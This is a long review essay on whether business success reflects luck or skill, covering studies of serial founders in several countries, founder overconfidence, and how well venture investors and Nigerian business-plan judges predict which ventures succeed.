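### Luck or skill

Some altruists consider founding a company so they can give away the profits, and they have disagreed about how much of a founder's success is luck. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do good, published *Entrepreneurship* (2012) by Carl Shulman, then its director of careers research. The piece compares founding to poker rather than roulette. Even the best poker players can't count on winning on any one night, but some will predictably earn more than others on average.

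Shulman's evidence included an early version of the Gompers study. *Skill vs. Luck in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* (Gompers, Kovner and colleagues, 2006) attributed a large part of success to skill. The researchers later changed the title and gave more weight to reputation. Shulman raises a similar doubt in a footnote, that easier access to funding and connections might explain a good part of the pattern.

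West (2015), in *You are a Lottery Ticket*, cites the same study for nearly the opposite conclusion. West considers a rise from 20% to 30% modest, and calls the idea of "superstar" founders "just factually wrong". West argues that the choice of industry matters more than most of what founders do afterwards. Jeff Bezos started Amazon because he noticed that internet use was growing quickly and that online shops had a tax advantage, not because he had a special talent for selling books. West advises founders to look at how similar companies have done before committing to an idea. West describes dropping a plan for software to predict coding errors because few people used existing tools of that kind.

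West also cites McGahan and Porter, who attributed 19% of the variation in companies' profits to their industry and 32% to everything else about the company. A commenter pointed out that the companies they studied were large and established, with average assets of around $500 million, so the figures may not apply to startups.

Another commenter, whom West addresses as Paul, objected that choosing a promising industry is itself a skill. If Uber's founders started the company because smartphones were spreading, its success didn't depend on something "completely outside" their control. Paul also questioned a study in which founders' experience had little effect on the performance of biotechnology startups, because the study counted how many companies a founder had previously run but not whether those companies had succeeded. Gompers and colleagues' results support that objection, because experience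 predicted little in their data until they separated past successes from failures.

Paul thought the gap between first-timers and founders who had already succeeded was fairly large, and West eventually agreed that the two of them differed mainly about its size. The size is hard to judge partly because a modest gap in results can hide a much larger gap in ability. If half of all founders had a 35% chance of success and the other half had a 7% chance, 21% would succeed overall, and five in six of the successful ones would come from the stronger half. If those successful founders all tried again with the same odds, 30.3% would succeed, the rate that Gompers and colleagues found. Founders' chances could therefore differ fivefold even though most of those who had succeeded once would fail the next time.

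In this example, 18.5% of the founders who failed would succeed on a second attempt. The rate in the data was 21.8%, which is consistent with investors refusing to back many of the weaker founders again.

But the gap in results doesn't prove that founders differ in ability. The same gap would appear if every founder began with a 21% chance of success and a first success brought enough staff, customers and money to raise the next chance to 30%.

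## Repeat founders in ordinary business records

Every founder in the studies of venture-backed companies had already persuaded an investor to back them. Tax and business registers also include founders who had not, but most of the businesses in them are small. The typical new Danish firm employs nobody except its owner. Researchers who use registers measure success by how long a business lasts, how much it sells or how productive it is.

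### Texas shops and Danish firms

*Serial Entrepreneurship* (Lafontaine and Shaw, 2016) covers every establishment that opened in Texas between 1990 and 2011 to sell retail goods and services. Repeat founders ran 25.6% of the businesses, and founders with earlier experience kept their next business open longer. A 2014 working paper by Lafontaine and Shaw with the same title counted almost 2.3 million businesses. Only 8% had a founder who was still running an earlier one, so most repeat founders in Texas had closed or given up a business before opening the next.

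In *The Productivity Advantage of Serial Entrepreneurs* (2019), Shaw and Sørensen also looked at sales, using Danish data from 2001 to 2013. Repeat founders' firms sold 98% more than those of people who founded only one. They also used more staff and equipment, but were still 49% more productive after adjusting for that.

Shaw and Sørensen (2017), in a working paper with the same title, give lower figures, 67% and 39%, mostly because they report differences in the logarithm of sales as percentages. A difference of 0.67 in logarithms means that sales are e^0.67 ≈ 1.95 times as high, or 95% higher. The 39% likewise converts to 48%.

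The working paper covers 215,645 new firms and 190,834 founders. About 10% of the founders started more than one firm, and they accounted for about 20% of the firms. Their firms already sold more than other firms when they opened, and differences in the founders' age, sex and education explained almost none of this advantage. After that, their firms' sales grew only slightly faster than other firms', and their productivity didn't grow.

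Part of the gap may come from how Denmark keeps its records. Sole traders have a single registration number, so someone who opens two businesses as a sole trader looks like a one-time founder. Identifiable repeat founders are therefore more likely to run limited companies, which tend to be larger. Limited companies made up 69% of repeat founders' firms and 24% of other founders' firms. Shaw and Sørensen think the error is small because very few sole traders had more than one workplace, but that check would miss people who closed one business before opening another.

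As with venture-backed companies, first-time founders still produced most of the successes. One-time founders ran about 65% of the Danish firms with annual sales above $1 million.

### Comparing owners with themselves

A gap between repeat founders and everyone else could reflect ability, learning or both. Lafontaine and Shaw tried to separate them by comparing each owner's later businesses with that owner's earlier ones, a method economists call owner fixed effects. Suppose a woman's first shop lasts two years, her second three and her third four. Her natural talent presumably didn't change, so it can't explain the improvement. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2014) says in a summary of the study that a founder who was merely talented would succeed at the same rate every time. The Texas owners improved, and Lafontaine and Shaw concluded that experience had taught them useful skills.

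The method removes fixed differences between people, but it can still mislead when only some of them try again. In a simple example, owners learn nothing from experience, and luck alone decides whether a shop lasts one year or five, with equal odds. Owners whose shops last five years never open another. Those whose shops close after a year all try again, and their second shops last three years on average. The average repeat owner therefore seems to have gained two years from experience, even though each owner is compared only with themselves.

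Founders' results can also improve because founders are choosy. In *Serial Entrepreneurship in China*, Brandt, Dai and colleagues (2024) model founders who have lasting skills but never get better with practice. Each founder receives a new business idea of uncertain quality and acts on it only if it is good enough. If skills carry over strongly from one firm to the next, second firms are more productive on average than first ones, because founders pass over the bad ideas.

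This weakens one argument, based on the Danish data, that founders learn from experience. Walsh (2019) reports in *When Starting Companies, Experience Matters* that repeat founders' second firms sold 55% more than their first. Shaw argues that luck doesn't repeat and that talent alone would make the two firms about equally successful, so the founders must have learned something. But they may also have had more money by then, or waited for a better idea.

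### Who starts again

Rocha, Carneiro and Varum (2013), in *Serial entrepreneurship, learning by doing and self-selection*, dealt with this problem by also studying former owners who didn't return to business ownership. They used a survey that every private Portuguese firm with at least one employee must complete. Of 219,462 people who had left their first business by the age of 50, 35,202 (16%) became owners again between 1993 and 2007.

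Only 13% of these owners had stayed in their first business for more than five years, compared with 41% in their second. The difference is not a fair measure of improvement, because people entered the sample only after leaving a first business, while 38% of them were still in their second when the records ended.

Rocha and colleagues therefore asked instead whether returning owners with more experience stayed longer in their second business than those with less. Each extra year in the first business was associated with a 1.5% lower risk of leaving the second at any given time, and returning to the same industry with a 22% lower risk.

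They then estimated jointly who would return to business and how long those people would stay. To predict who would return, they used facts such as education, the size of the last firm and whether the person had since taken a job. People who were more likely to return than these facts would predict also tended to last longer in their second business. This suggests that something unrecorded, such as ability, influenced both. After the researchers allowed for it, the benefit of extra years disappeared and the benefit of staying in the same industry fell to 15%. People who had founded their first business were about 8% more likely to leave the second than people who had bought theirs.

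The correction depends on statistical assumptions about the unrecorded advantage that nobody can check directly. The study also compares repeat owners only with one another, so its results wouldn't show whether everyone learns the essentials in the first few months. And leaving a business isn't always a failure. More educated owners left sooner, perhaps because they could find better jobs elsewhere.

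Chen (2013) reached a similar conclusion in *Selection and Serial Entrepreneurs*, using a long-running US survey. In Chen's model, people start out unsure of their ability and judge it from their results, which influence whether they start another business. Experienced founders would then do better through selection alone. Rocha and colleagues report that Chen tested this on about 3,200 repeat founders, using first-year income from a new business. Ability explained the results better than learning from experience did, except when the new business was in an industry closely related to the founder's earlier experience.

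However, the founders who start again aren't always the able ones. Nielsen and Sarasvathy (2016), in *A Market for Lemons in Serial Entrepreneurship?*, used Danish registers from 1980 to 2007 and found that founders who had failed were more likely to start again than those who had succeeded, even after excluding people who might have had little choice, such as the long-term unemployed. Founders with certain skills and contacts were less likely to close their second business, even if their first had failed, but they were no more likely to start one.

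The title refers to George Akerlof's 1970 account of markets where good products disappear and bad ones ("lemons") remain. Nielsen and Sarasvathy suggest that founders misjudge why their first business succeeded or failed and become too confident or not confident enough. This is their interpretation, since registers don't record confidence.

In the venture capital data of Gompers and colleagues, successful founders were nearly twice as likely as failed ones to return. The Danish data probably differ because almost anyone can register an ordinary firm, while investors decide who gets a second chance at a venture-backed company. A donor who invites open applications may therefore get a pool more like the Danish one, with many applicants who failed before and few who succeeded. The Danish pattern doesn't hold everywhere, since in Portugal people whose first business had lasted longer were more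 likely to return.

### How much of the advantage is learning

If repeat founders' first firms already did better than other people's first firms, lessons from an earlier firm can't explain the difference, because the founders hadn't started one yet.

In *Serial Entrepreneurs and the Macroeconomy*, De Vera, Félix and colleagues (2025) made this comparison using Portuguese records from 1986 to 2017. They defined repeat owners as people who at some point owned at least two firms at once. These owners' first firms averaged 9.3 workers and their later firms 11.9, compared with 5.4 for other firms. Brandt and colleagues made the same comparison for China by linking a registry of all firms to financial data for 2008–2012. They measured productivity relative to firms in the same industry, province and year.

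The table shows how much better repeat founders' firms did than other founders' firms. The Danish figures are rough estimates. They assume that each repeat founder had two firms, that the two averaged 98% more sales than other firms, and that the second sold 55% more than the first. The Chinese figures are converted from logarithms.

| Study | Measure | First firms | Later firms |
|---|---|---|---|
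| Shaw and Sørensen (Denmark) | Sales | about 55% higher | about 140% higher |
| De Vera and colleagues (Portugal) | Number of workers | 72% higher | 120% higher |
| Brandt and colleagues (China) | Productivity | 9% higher | 20% higher |

Between 40% and 60% of the later firms' advantage was already present in the first firms. Learning could therefore explain at most about 60% of it, and probably less, because the part that appeared only in later firms also reflects money, reputation and better ideas. The split is approximate, since many founders kept their first firm running after opening a second and may have used what they learned to improve both.

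The Portuguese data suggest that education and money matter a good deal. Before starting their first firm, repeat owners had about 1.4 more years of education than other owners and earned 25% more per hour. Their firms also had less debt. Their later firms were larger than their first ones but only about 4% more productive, and after adjustment for age and industry they grew slightly more slowly and closed slightly more often. If the founders had become much better at running a business, their later firms should also have shown clearer gains in productivity, growth and survival.

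De Vera and colleagues also found that people who closed one business before starting another did about as well as people who only ever owned one. Those who owned several firms at once did better. But the owners were not necessarily founders, and a rich investor who bought part of a thriving company would count as an owner. Some of the firms may have attracted a repeat owner because they were already doing well.

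In China, by contrast, founders who closed their first firm did well with the next. Their first firms were about 19% less productive than those of one-time founders, but their second firms were about 34% more productive. They may have learned from failure, but the same pattern would appear if founders close firms that turn out badly and start another only when they have a much better idea.

Founders may learn so little from experience because business results are hard to interpret. A café owner who closes after a year of roadworks can't easily tell whether the menu, the rent or the roadworks was to blame. In *No entrepreneur steps in the same river twice*, Patel, Tsionas and colleagues (2022) used a model in which people update their beliefs after each noisy result. They estimated learning for fifteen groups, defined by how many businesses a person had founded and how different the industries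 were. Overall, founders learned little more than they had at the start, and later businesses lasted only slightly longer.

Repeat ownership may matter more for finding unusually fast-growing firms. De Vera and colleagues counted a firm as high-growth if it was no more than five years old, had reached at least ten employees and had averaged at least 20% annual growth over three years. About 19% of repeat owners' firms met this standard at some point, compared with 7% of other firms. This is some evidence that repeat owners have more large successes as well as more modest ones, although a firm can meet the standard and still be far too small to make up for a venture fund's losses.

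### Moving to another industry

A donor who backs a businessperson's first charity is relying on experience from another field. The Texas results are the most encouraging evidence that experience carries over between fields. Lafontaine and Shaw found that experience in one kind of retail helped with another. A repair shop owner who opened a hair salon, for example, could expect it to last longer than a newcomer's. But experience in the same kind of business helped more, and experience in other kinds didn't help with restaurants.

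Other studies found less benefit. Chen found that learning carried over only between closely related industries. In Portugal, the advantage of returning to the same industry faded after eight or nine years away. Patel and colleagues found that founders had slightly more trouble learning when they worked in several industries.

Brandt and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence. About two thirds of China's repeat founders changed industry for their second firm. The second firms of founders who stayed in the same industry were about twice as productive as those of one-time founders, while the second firms of those who switched were about 10% less productive than one-time founders' firms.

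Switching industries probably wasn't the main cause of the difference. The switchers' first firms were already about 9% less productive than those of one-time founders, while the first firms of those who stayed were about 63% more productive. People who do badly in one industry have a reason to try another. The switchers also had more capital despite their lower productivity, and Brandt and colleagues suspect that easier access to loans let many of them open another firm.

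A fairer test is how well the productivity of a founder's first firm predicts that of their second. If one founder's first firm was twice as productive as another's, their second firm would be expected to be about 22% more productive than the other founder's if both stayed in their industries, and about 10% more productive if both switched. First-firm productivity was therefore about half as predictive when founders changed industries.

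None of these studies follows anyone from business into charity. The Danish data leave out schools, nursing homes and hospitals because these don't pay value-added tax, and the Texas data cover only sellers of taxable goods and services. The data therefore omit many of the fields charities work in.

If the Chinese pattern carried over, a donor assessing a founder who wants to run a vaccination programme should give success in retail about half as much weight as similar success in health care. Even half may be too much, because retailers learn from what customers buy, and a charity's beneficiaries usually don't pay for what they receive. Someone whose company delivered medicines to rural clinics would be a closer match, because they would already know the clinics, suppliers and roads.

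## Surveys of founder confidence and later results

Business registers don't record founders' expectations, so researchers have to ask founders about their chances of success and then follow their businesses to learn whether the overconfident ones do better.

People often confuse whether overconfidence leads people to start ventures with whether it helps those ventures succeed. If it did only the first, most founders would be overconfident even though it didn't help them, and a donor who noticed this could easily conclude that overconfidence leads to success.

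### Who decides to found

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg published the best-known survey of founder confidence in 1988. *Beyond hubris* (Hayward, Forster and colleagues, 2010) reports that 81% of the 2,994 founders surveyed put their venture's chance of success above 70%, and about a third were certain of success. Only about half of new businesses last five years, so the founders as a group seem to have been overconfident.

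Cooper and colleagues surveyed only people who had already founded a company, so these figures don't show whether the confidence came before or after founding. Both seem to happen. *Curb Your Enthusiasm* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research which found that people who became self-employed were already optimists, and that self-employment then made them more optimistic.

*Effect of the different forms of overconfidence on venture creation* (Vörös, 2020) describes a dispute among researchers over which kind of overconfidence leads people to start companies. Bolger, Pulford and Colman ran market games in which too many players entered because they overestimated themselves and ignored the size of the market and the number of rivals. Moore and Cain's experiments pointed instead to overplacement, the tendency to rate oneself too highly relative to others. Cain, Moore and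 Haran later found that people prefer markets that look easy to enter, and easy tasks encourage overplacement.

Vörös replies that running a new business can feel hard even when the market looks easy to enter, and hard tasks encourage overestimation instead. Vörös tested this with the Global Entrepreneurship Monitor, which surveys representative samples of adults in each participating country, and found that new founders were overconfident because they focused on themselves. For example, a founder who makes water filters would overestimate her sales because she thinks about her own product and hardly considers her competitors.

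Vörös also linked founding to overprecision, here meaning too much certainty in beliefs that support the decision to found. A new founder may notice stories about successful startups and skip those about failures. But overprecision could also develop after the decision. Vörös suggests that founders who run into unexpected trouble may adjust their beliefs to feel better about carrying on.

A much larger but less formal survey suggests that personality matters more for founding a startup than for succeeding with one. In *What 20,000 People Taught Us About Entrepreneurship and Startups*, Greenberg and Over analysed answers from people who had used an online tool to assess their aptitude for startups. More than a third had started a company. Given one founder and one non-founder, a model based on their answers correctly identified the founder 79% of the time. Apart from age, the best predictor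 of being a founder was willingness to take large risks. Among founders, similar models explained only 10–14% of the variation in success and in money raised. These percentages measure different things, but Greenberg and Over also conclude that founding a startup was easier to predict than how well it would do.

### What happens after the launch

In *Overconfidence and entrepreneurship*, Kraft, Guenther and colleagues (2022) combined the results of 62 earlier studies. They examined three kinds of overconfidence separately (overestimation, overplacement and overprecision) in each of three phases of founding. The effects varied by kind, which helps explain why earlier researchers reached conflicting conclusions.

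*The Curse of Overconfidence*, from Smith School of Business, appears to summarise the same analysis. It divides founding into periods before, during and after launch. Clear harm appeared only after launch, and usually only from overprecision.

This makes sense, because there is little evidence to ignore before a launch. Afterwards, a founder has sales figures and customer complaints, and if she is too sure of her forecast, she has a reason to dismiss them. Suppose the filter maker is certain that she will sell about 10,000 filters in her first year, but sells only 1,000 in the first three months. If she treats that as a bad quarter and orders parts for the other 9,000, she may run out of money. If she were less sure of the same forecast, she would order fewer.

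But the absence of clear harm isn't a benefit, and the summary gives no reason to think that overestimation or overplacement helps a company after it launches.

The case for overconfidence is stronger among chief executives. Burkhard, Sirén and colleagues (2022), in *Nothing Ventured, Nothing Gained*, combined 199 studies and found that overconfident chief executives can create value by taking more strategic risks. This challenges the usual view that overconfidence harms performance. The benefit may not extend to founders, because a company with established products and cash reserves can survive a failure that would put a startup out of business.

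Most studies of founders' optimism find that it is associated with worse results. *Thanks, but No Thanks*, a paper on optimism and outside funding, describes the relationship found in earlier research as at best curved and mostly negative. In one of the most prominent studies, *Entrepreneurs' Optimism and New Venture Performance*, Hmieleski and Baron (2009) found that revenue and staff grew more slowly at companies with more optimistic founders. According to a blog summary called *Optimism*, they studied 207 founders whose companies were 5.7 years old on average. The negative relationship was strongest for founders who had considerable founding experience and worked in fast-changing markets.

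Dawson and colleagues have some of the best evidence, because they measured optimism while people were still employees. They used the British Household Panel Survey, which began with about 12,000 people in 1991 and interviewed them every year until 2008. The survey recorded people's financial expectations and what happened, so the researchers could identify those whose forecasts were too high. People with above-average optimism later earned about 30% less from self-employment than those with below-average optimism, after adjustment for their earlier earnings as employees.

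Optimists may earn less because they start worse businesses, even if they would run any given business just as well as realists. Suppose everyone has a salary of £30,000 and an idea for a business that would earn between nothing and £60,000, with every amount equally likely. Realists start a business only if it would earn more than their salary. Half of them start one, and those founders earn £45,000 on average. Optimists add £10,000 to every forecast, so they also start businesses that will earn between £20,000 and £30,000. Two thirds of them start one, and those founders earn £40,000 on average.

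If this explanation is right, a founder's optimism matters mainly because it makes a weak project more likely. A donor who can judge the project independently would lose little by backing an optimist, but one who relies on the founder's forecast should expect less than the founder promises.

Among people who remained employees, the optimists earned more. Dawson and colleagues think this results from how they measured optimism. Someone who falls ill and earns less than expected looks like an optimist that year, and their earnings then recover. The same effect should have hidden some of the harm from optimism among the self-employed.

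The researchers also checked whether they were measuring a lasting trait. People who later divorced had been optimistic about money too, which fits the idea that optimists make rash decisions in several parts of life.

Still, a survey of this size would probably contain no enormous company, so it can't show whether optimism raises the chance of building one.

Other research suggests that optimism affects what founders do after a setback. *Optimistic entrepreneurs and new product introductions in high technology industries* (2018) covers 333 young US companies. Companies introduced new products at the highest rate when their founders were optimistic and their results had fallen short of their goals. People who back bold founders hope for this persistence, but introducing a new product doesn't mean it will succeed.

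*Failing to Learn from Failure* combines company data with a laboratory experiment on 205 entrepreneurs. In the experiment, the more optimistic entrepreneurs were less likely to revise their expectations after negative feedback, and revised them by less. Their innovation was also less effective. Optimists may therefore try again more often but learn less from each attempt.

Lowe and Ziedonis (2006), in *Overoptimism and the performance of entrepreneurial firms*, examined efforts to turn university inventions into products and concluded that overoptimism did not appear to be the determining factor. Szerb and Vörös (2018) cite the same study as evidence that overconfidence can prolong poor performance. The two readings are compatible, since someone can have good reasons to start a company and still take too long to close it.

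### A U-shaped relationship

Everett and Fairchild (2015), in *A Theory of Entrepreneurial Overconfidence, Effort, and Firm Outcomes*, propose that founders are most likely to succeed if they have either very little overconfidence or a great deal. They base this on a mathematical model rather than data. In the model, a founder chooses between a safe project and a risky one, and then decides how hard to work. The safe project always succeeds but pays less. For the risky one:

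chance of success = ability × effort

An overconfident founder overrates her ability, so she is more willing to choose a risky project, which lowers her chance of success. But she also works harder on it, because she thinks her effort will achieve more than it will.

For example, suppose a founder owns half of a company and investors own the rest. The safe project pays $3.6 million and the risky one pays $20 million if it succeeds. Effort costs her 5 × effort² in millions of dollars, counting her time and strain as money. Her true ability is 0.5, but she believes it is b. Her half of a success is worth $10 million, so she chooses the effort that maximises:

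10 × b × effort − 5 × effort²

Her best choice is an effort of b, which by her own estimate gives her an expected gain of $5b² million. Her half of the safe project is worth $1.8 million, so she takes the risky one only if b is above 0.6. The table shows her actual prospects at three levels of confidence.

| Ability she believes she has | Project | True chance of success | Her true expected gain | Investors' expected gain |
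|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (accurate) | Safe | 100% | $1.8 million | $1.8 million |
| 0.7 | Risky | 35% | $1.05 million | $3.5 million |
| 0.9 | Risky | 45% | $0.45 million | $4.5 million |

The founder's chance of success drops sharply when she switches to the risky project, then rises as she becomes more overconfident. She is worse off because she works harder than the true odds justify. Her investors gain because they share the winnings but not the work. These effects don't settle whether society as a whole gains.

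Everett and Fairchild also find that overconfidence has weaker effects when outside investors own more of the company. A founder with a smaller share has less to gain from taking risks or working hard, even if she is overconfident.

The model gives a donor little reason to look for very overconfident founders. Its high success rate at low overconfidence comes entirely from the safe project, which Everett and Fairchild suggest thinking of as keeping a day job, and people who do that rarely approach donors. Among people who choose the risky project, the model implies that more confidence always raises the chance of success, but most of the survey evidence suggests the opposite. One likely reason for the difference is that the founder in the model never receives bad news, so she can't make the mistake of ignoring it.

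Anglin et al. (2016) found a curved relationship between the collective optimism of US business owners from 1993 to 2010 and the creation and growth of ventures. The relationship depended on how quickly the business environment was changing. But because the study measured the general mood, it can't show whether a confident founder does better than a cautious one who starts at the same time.

### Why measures of confidence mislead

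To measure overconfidence, researchers need to know both how good founders think they are and how good they really are. Founders' real ability is hard to measure, so researchers often use a substitute. Everett and Fairchild report that Malmendier and Tate classed executives as overconfident if they held on to their stock options for too long. Holding options is risky because their value depends on the company's share price. But an executive might also hold them because she correctly believes the company is doing well.

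Surveys of founders also fail to separate overconfidence from justified confidence. Szerb and Vörös cite a review by Miao and others of 26 studies, which found a correlation of 0.309 between founders' belief in their own abilities and their companies' performance. This is one of the stronger results in favour of confident founders, but it means that belief accounts for only about 10% of the variation in performance (0.309² ≈ 0.095). Some of those founders also believed in their abilities because they were in fact skilled. A confidence survey would give the same score to two founders who rate themselves as excellent at sales, even if one has ten successful years in sales and the other has never sold anything.

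Asking founders about their early confidence after they know how their company did can also distort the answers. They may remember having been more confident if the company is thriving than if it has closed. Founders also tend to remember their past forecasts as more accurate than they were. Greenberg and Over found a similar problem in their own survey. Founders who said they would become investors if they made a billion dollars had raised more money, but dealing with investors may have given them the idea.

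Surveys of existing companies also leave out those that have closed, which can make optimism look harmful when it isn't. Suppose 100 optimists and 100 realists each start a company, and half of the companies in each group are weak. The realists soon close 40 of their 50 weak companies, but the optimists close only 10 of theirs. A researcher who surveys the remaining companies a few years later will find that 83% of the realists' are strong, compared with 56% of the optimists', even though the two groups began with equally good companies. Hmieleski and Baron studied companies that were almost six years old on average, so earlier closures could explain part of their result.

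The bias can also go the other way and make optimism look better than it is. If optimists take bigger gambles, many of their companies will close early and disappear from the sample, while the survivors will include the gambles that paid off.

Some researchers test founders with general knowledge questions instead, as Bernoster and colleagues did with students. *“Yes, we know!” (Over)confidence in general knowledge among Austrian entrepreneurs* cites studies in which founders whose certainty matched their accuracy had better results. But a founder who is overconfident about general knowledge, such as the length of the Nile, may still judge her customers well.

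Binnendyk and Pennycook (2024), in *Individual differences in overconfidence*, say it is unclear whether overconfidence is a general trait or depends on the subject. Li, Hale and Moore (2024), in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, asked people to forecast baseball results, solve visual puzzles and guess weights. Overestimation and overplacement weren't stable across the tasks. Overprecision may have been, but the result depended on how the researchers asked about it.

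A donor therefore can't learn much about a founder's forecasts from how confident she seems in general. Comparing her past forecasts in the same field with what happened would be more useful.

### How unbiased people can look overconfident

Even people who judge the evidence perfectly can look overconfident in a survey. The economists Benoît and Dubra made this point in 2011, and Chwolka and Raith use it to try to "debunk the myth of the overconfident entrepreneur".

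Suppose that half of 100 new founders are skilled, but none of them knows whether they are. They face an early test, such as winning a first customer. All 50 skilled founders pass, and so do 25 of the others. Since 50 of the 75 who passed are skilled, each founder who passed can reasonably conclude that they have a 67% chance of being skilled.

If a researcher now asks the founders whether they are in the top half, 75% will say yes. Each has drawn the correct conclusion from the available evidence, but the group seems to show overplacement because only 50% can be right.

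Researchers can avoid this mistake by asking founders for probabilities. In the example, 75 founders put their chance of being skilled at 67% and the other 25 put it at zero, for an average of 50%. That matches the share who are skilled, as it should when people judge the evidence correctly.

Cooper and colleagues did ask founders for probabilities, and the founders do badly on this test. About a third were certain of success, and roughly another 48% put their chances above 70%. Even if everyone else had put theirs at zero, the average would have been about 67%, and the real average was presumably higher.

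About two thirds of US businesses last two years, so the founders' answers could have been accurate if "success" meant staying open for a year or two, or if the founders surveyed happened to be unusually good. Otherwise, they overestimated their chances in a way that unbiased reasoning can't explain.

### Confidence and founding again

Hayward and colleagues argue that overconfidence also has a delayed benefit, because it helps founders recover from a failure and try again. They build on a theory by the psychologist Barbara Fredrickson, one of the four researchers, that positive emotions make people more open to new ideas and help them form relationships that outlast the emotions.

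According to this argument, confident founders feel more excited and secure while building their first company. They think more flexibly and form closer ties with colleagues and investors. If the company fails, they recover from the loss more quickly, and they still have people who will work with them or lend them money. Researchers who count only the losses from the first company would then overstate the harm of overconfidence.

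Hayward and colleagues didn't test this, and they also describe how the opposite could happen. Overconfident founders may raise too little money, spend it too fast and disappoint their backers. The founders most likely to start again could then be those least likely to learn from their mistakes. The Danish finding that failed founders returned more often than successful ones fits either account.

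If confidence leads founders to start another venture, repeat founders will tend to be more confident than first-time founders, whether or not confidence helps them succeed. A donor who prefers repeat founders would then unintentionally favor confident people. That could be a mistake, since Hmieleski and Baron found that optimism had the worst results among experienced founders in fast-changing markets. The donor could ask a returning founder for the forecasts she made for her last venture and ask how she changed them when results came in.

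## How well funders pick winners

A donor who funds risky projects relies on someone's judgement about which ones are worth the risk. Venture investing offers a way to test such judgement, because some firms score companies before investing and later learn what each one returned.

### Scores and returns

Kerr and colleagues studied the records of a large, successful venture capital firm that had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. The correlation between the partners' average score for a company and its eventual return multiple was 0.1, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The researchers also cite a study of angel investors, who put their own money into young companies. In that study, the correlation between the investors' initial interest in the deals they funded and the results was below 0.1.

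These figures understate investors' skill because they leave out the companies that investors rejected. Suppose a firm scores applicants from 1 to 10, and the chance of success rises steadily from 3% for a 1 to 30% for a 10. The firm funds only the 9s and 10s, which succeed 27% and 30% of the time. Among the funded companies, the scores barely predict success, even though across all applicants a 10 is ten times as likely to succeed as a 1.

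Statisticians call this problem restriction of range, and it can be severe. In a survey cited in *Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025), venture capitalists said they look at about 100 companies for each one they fund. If scores and results both followed a bell curve and a firm funded the top-scoring 1%, a correlation of 0.3 between them among all applicants would shrink to about 0.1 among the funded ones. Venture returns are much more lopsided, so this is only an illustration.

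### Funded and rejected companies

To measure skill properly, researchers need to know what happened to the companies that investors turned down. Jang and Kaplan had this information for an early-stage firm in Chicago that considered 8,815 startups between 2015 and 2021. The firm scored 366 of them in detail and funded 114. The table shows how startups in its target region, the US Midwest, had done by March 2024.

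| Result | Not scored | Scored but not funded | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised at least $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised at least $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised at least $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Failed | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The startups the firm funded were more than four times as likely to raise $10 million as those it dismissed at first glance. This is compatible with the result from Kerr and colleagues, because a firm can be good at rejecting weak companies without being able to rank the ones it keeps. Jang and Kaplan contrast the two results in a later version of the paper.

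Some of the funded startups' advantage may have come from the firm's support. The firm usually invested only about $100,000 and seldom took a board seat in its early years, but it did help companies raise more money, which is the study's measure of success. Its support can't explain why the startups it scored and then rejected did better than those it never scored.

Money raised is also an imperfect measure of success. By the end of 2022, half of the 26 investments that had raised at least $10 million were worth more than three times their cost, compared with 6 of the 63 that had raised less. But the firm's highest return, almost 70 times its money, came from a company that had raised less than $1 million.

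The firm gave separate scores for a startup's team, product, market and prospects for exit or further funding. The team score covered the founders' skills, passion and experience, including earlier ventures. It predicted whether a startup would raise $1 million, but not whether it would raise $10 million or fail. The product score, and to a lesser extent the market score, better predicted the larger amounts.

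Jang and Kaplan take this as a sign that investors give too much weight to founders, but the evidence is suggestive at best. After adjustment for industry and date, the team score no longer had a clear effect on which startups the firm funded. Fewer than 30 of the scored startups raised $25 million, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit from a strong team. Startups that scored well on both team and product were also more likely to raise large amounts.

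If a good team helps a startup raise its first million whether or not the business works, a good team may also help a charity win its next grant. Later grants from other donors would then be weak evidence that a project is succeeding.

Investors also seem to choose worse when they are distracted, which suggests that selection takes skill. *Busy Venture Capitalists* (2024) looked at startups that partners invested in while busy with another company's stock-market listing. These startups were 9.3% less likely to go public or be acquired than those backed by investors who weren't busy with a listing, and their exit multiples were 18.8% lower. The busy partners may have screened the startups less carefully, but they may also have given them less help afterwards.

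A long list of past winners is weaker evidence of skill. *Human Capital in Venture Capital* (Jackson and Strebulaev, 2026) studied more than 100,000 people at US venture firms and found that 5% of venture capitalists generated 90% of the profits. Luck alone could produce a similar split. If 100 investors each picked ten companies at random and one company in 200 became a giant, about five investors would own a giant and take most of the profits.

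### A business plan contest in Nigeria

Many donors choose among written proposals, much as judges of business plan contests do. McKenzie and Sansone's *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* studies YouWiN!, a Nigerian contest that attracted almost 24,000 applicants in 2011. After a first screening and a training course, 4,517 people submitted full business plans, which averaged 13,000 words plus spreadsheets. Twenty trained judges scored the plans without knowing who had written them, usually spending 30 to 45 minutes on each.

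The contest awarded 1,200 grants averaging almost $50,000. High scorers received 480 of them, and the organisers drew the other 720 winners at random from the remaining semi-finalists. This let McKenzie and Sansone compare scores with results separately for winners and non-winners.

Three years later, the scores of people who hadn't won were unrelated to whether they had a business running, how many workers it had, or its sales and profits. Among winners, those with higher scores had slightly more workers. But they had also received larger grants, and the relationship was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for grant size.

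The judges had large differences to predict. Among winners whose businesses were running, one at the 90th percentile had 20 workers, five times as many as one at the 10th. The judges may have predicted poorly partly because everyone had passed the first screening, which would leave smaller differences between applicants. But the winners' scores still ranged from 30 to 91 out of 100, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

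McKenzie and Sansone then tested other ways to predict which of the non-winners would have a business running, using cases they had held back. Predicting that every non-winner would have one was correct 58.8% of the time, and the judges' scores did no better. Predictions based on a short test of abstract reasoning were correct 67.1% of the time. Machine-learning models given 566 facts about each applicant were correct between 60.2% and 66.2% of the time. Even the best models typically identified only a fifth of the businesses that ended up in the top tenth.

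The researchers gave the reasoning test after the contest and assumed that people would have scored similarly before it. Among the non-winners, optimistic owners did better, unlike in most of the surveys of founders. However, the researchers asked some of the attitude questions only in follow-up surveys, when owners may already have known how their business was doing. Grit, a measure of perseverance, didn't predict success.

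Judges sometimes do better than this. McKenzie and Sansone report that in a smaller contest in Ghana, both the judges and a set of survey questions predicted results with some success.

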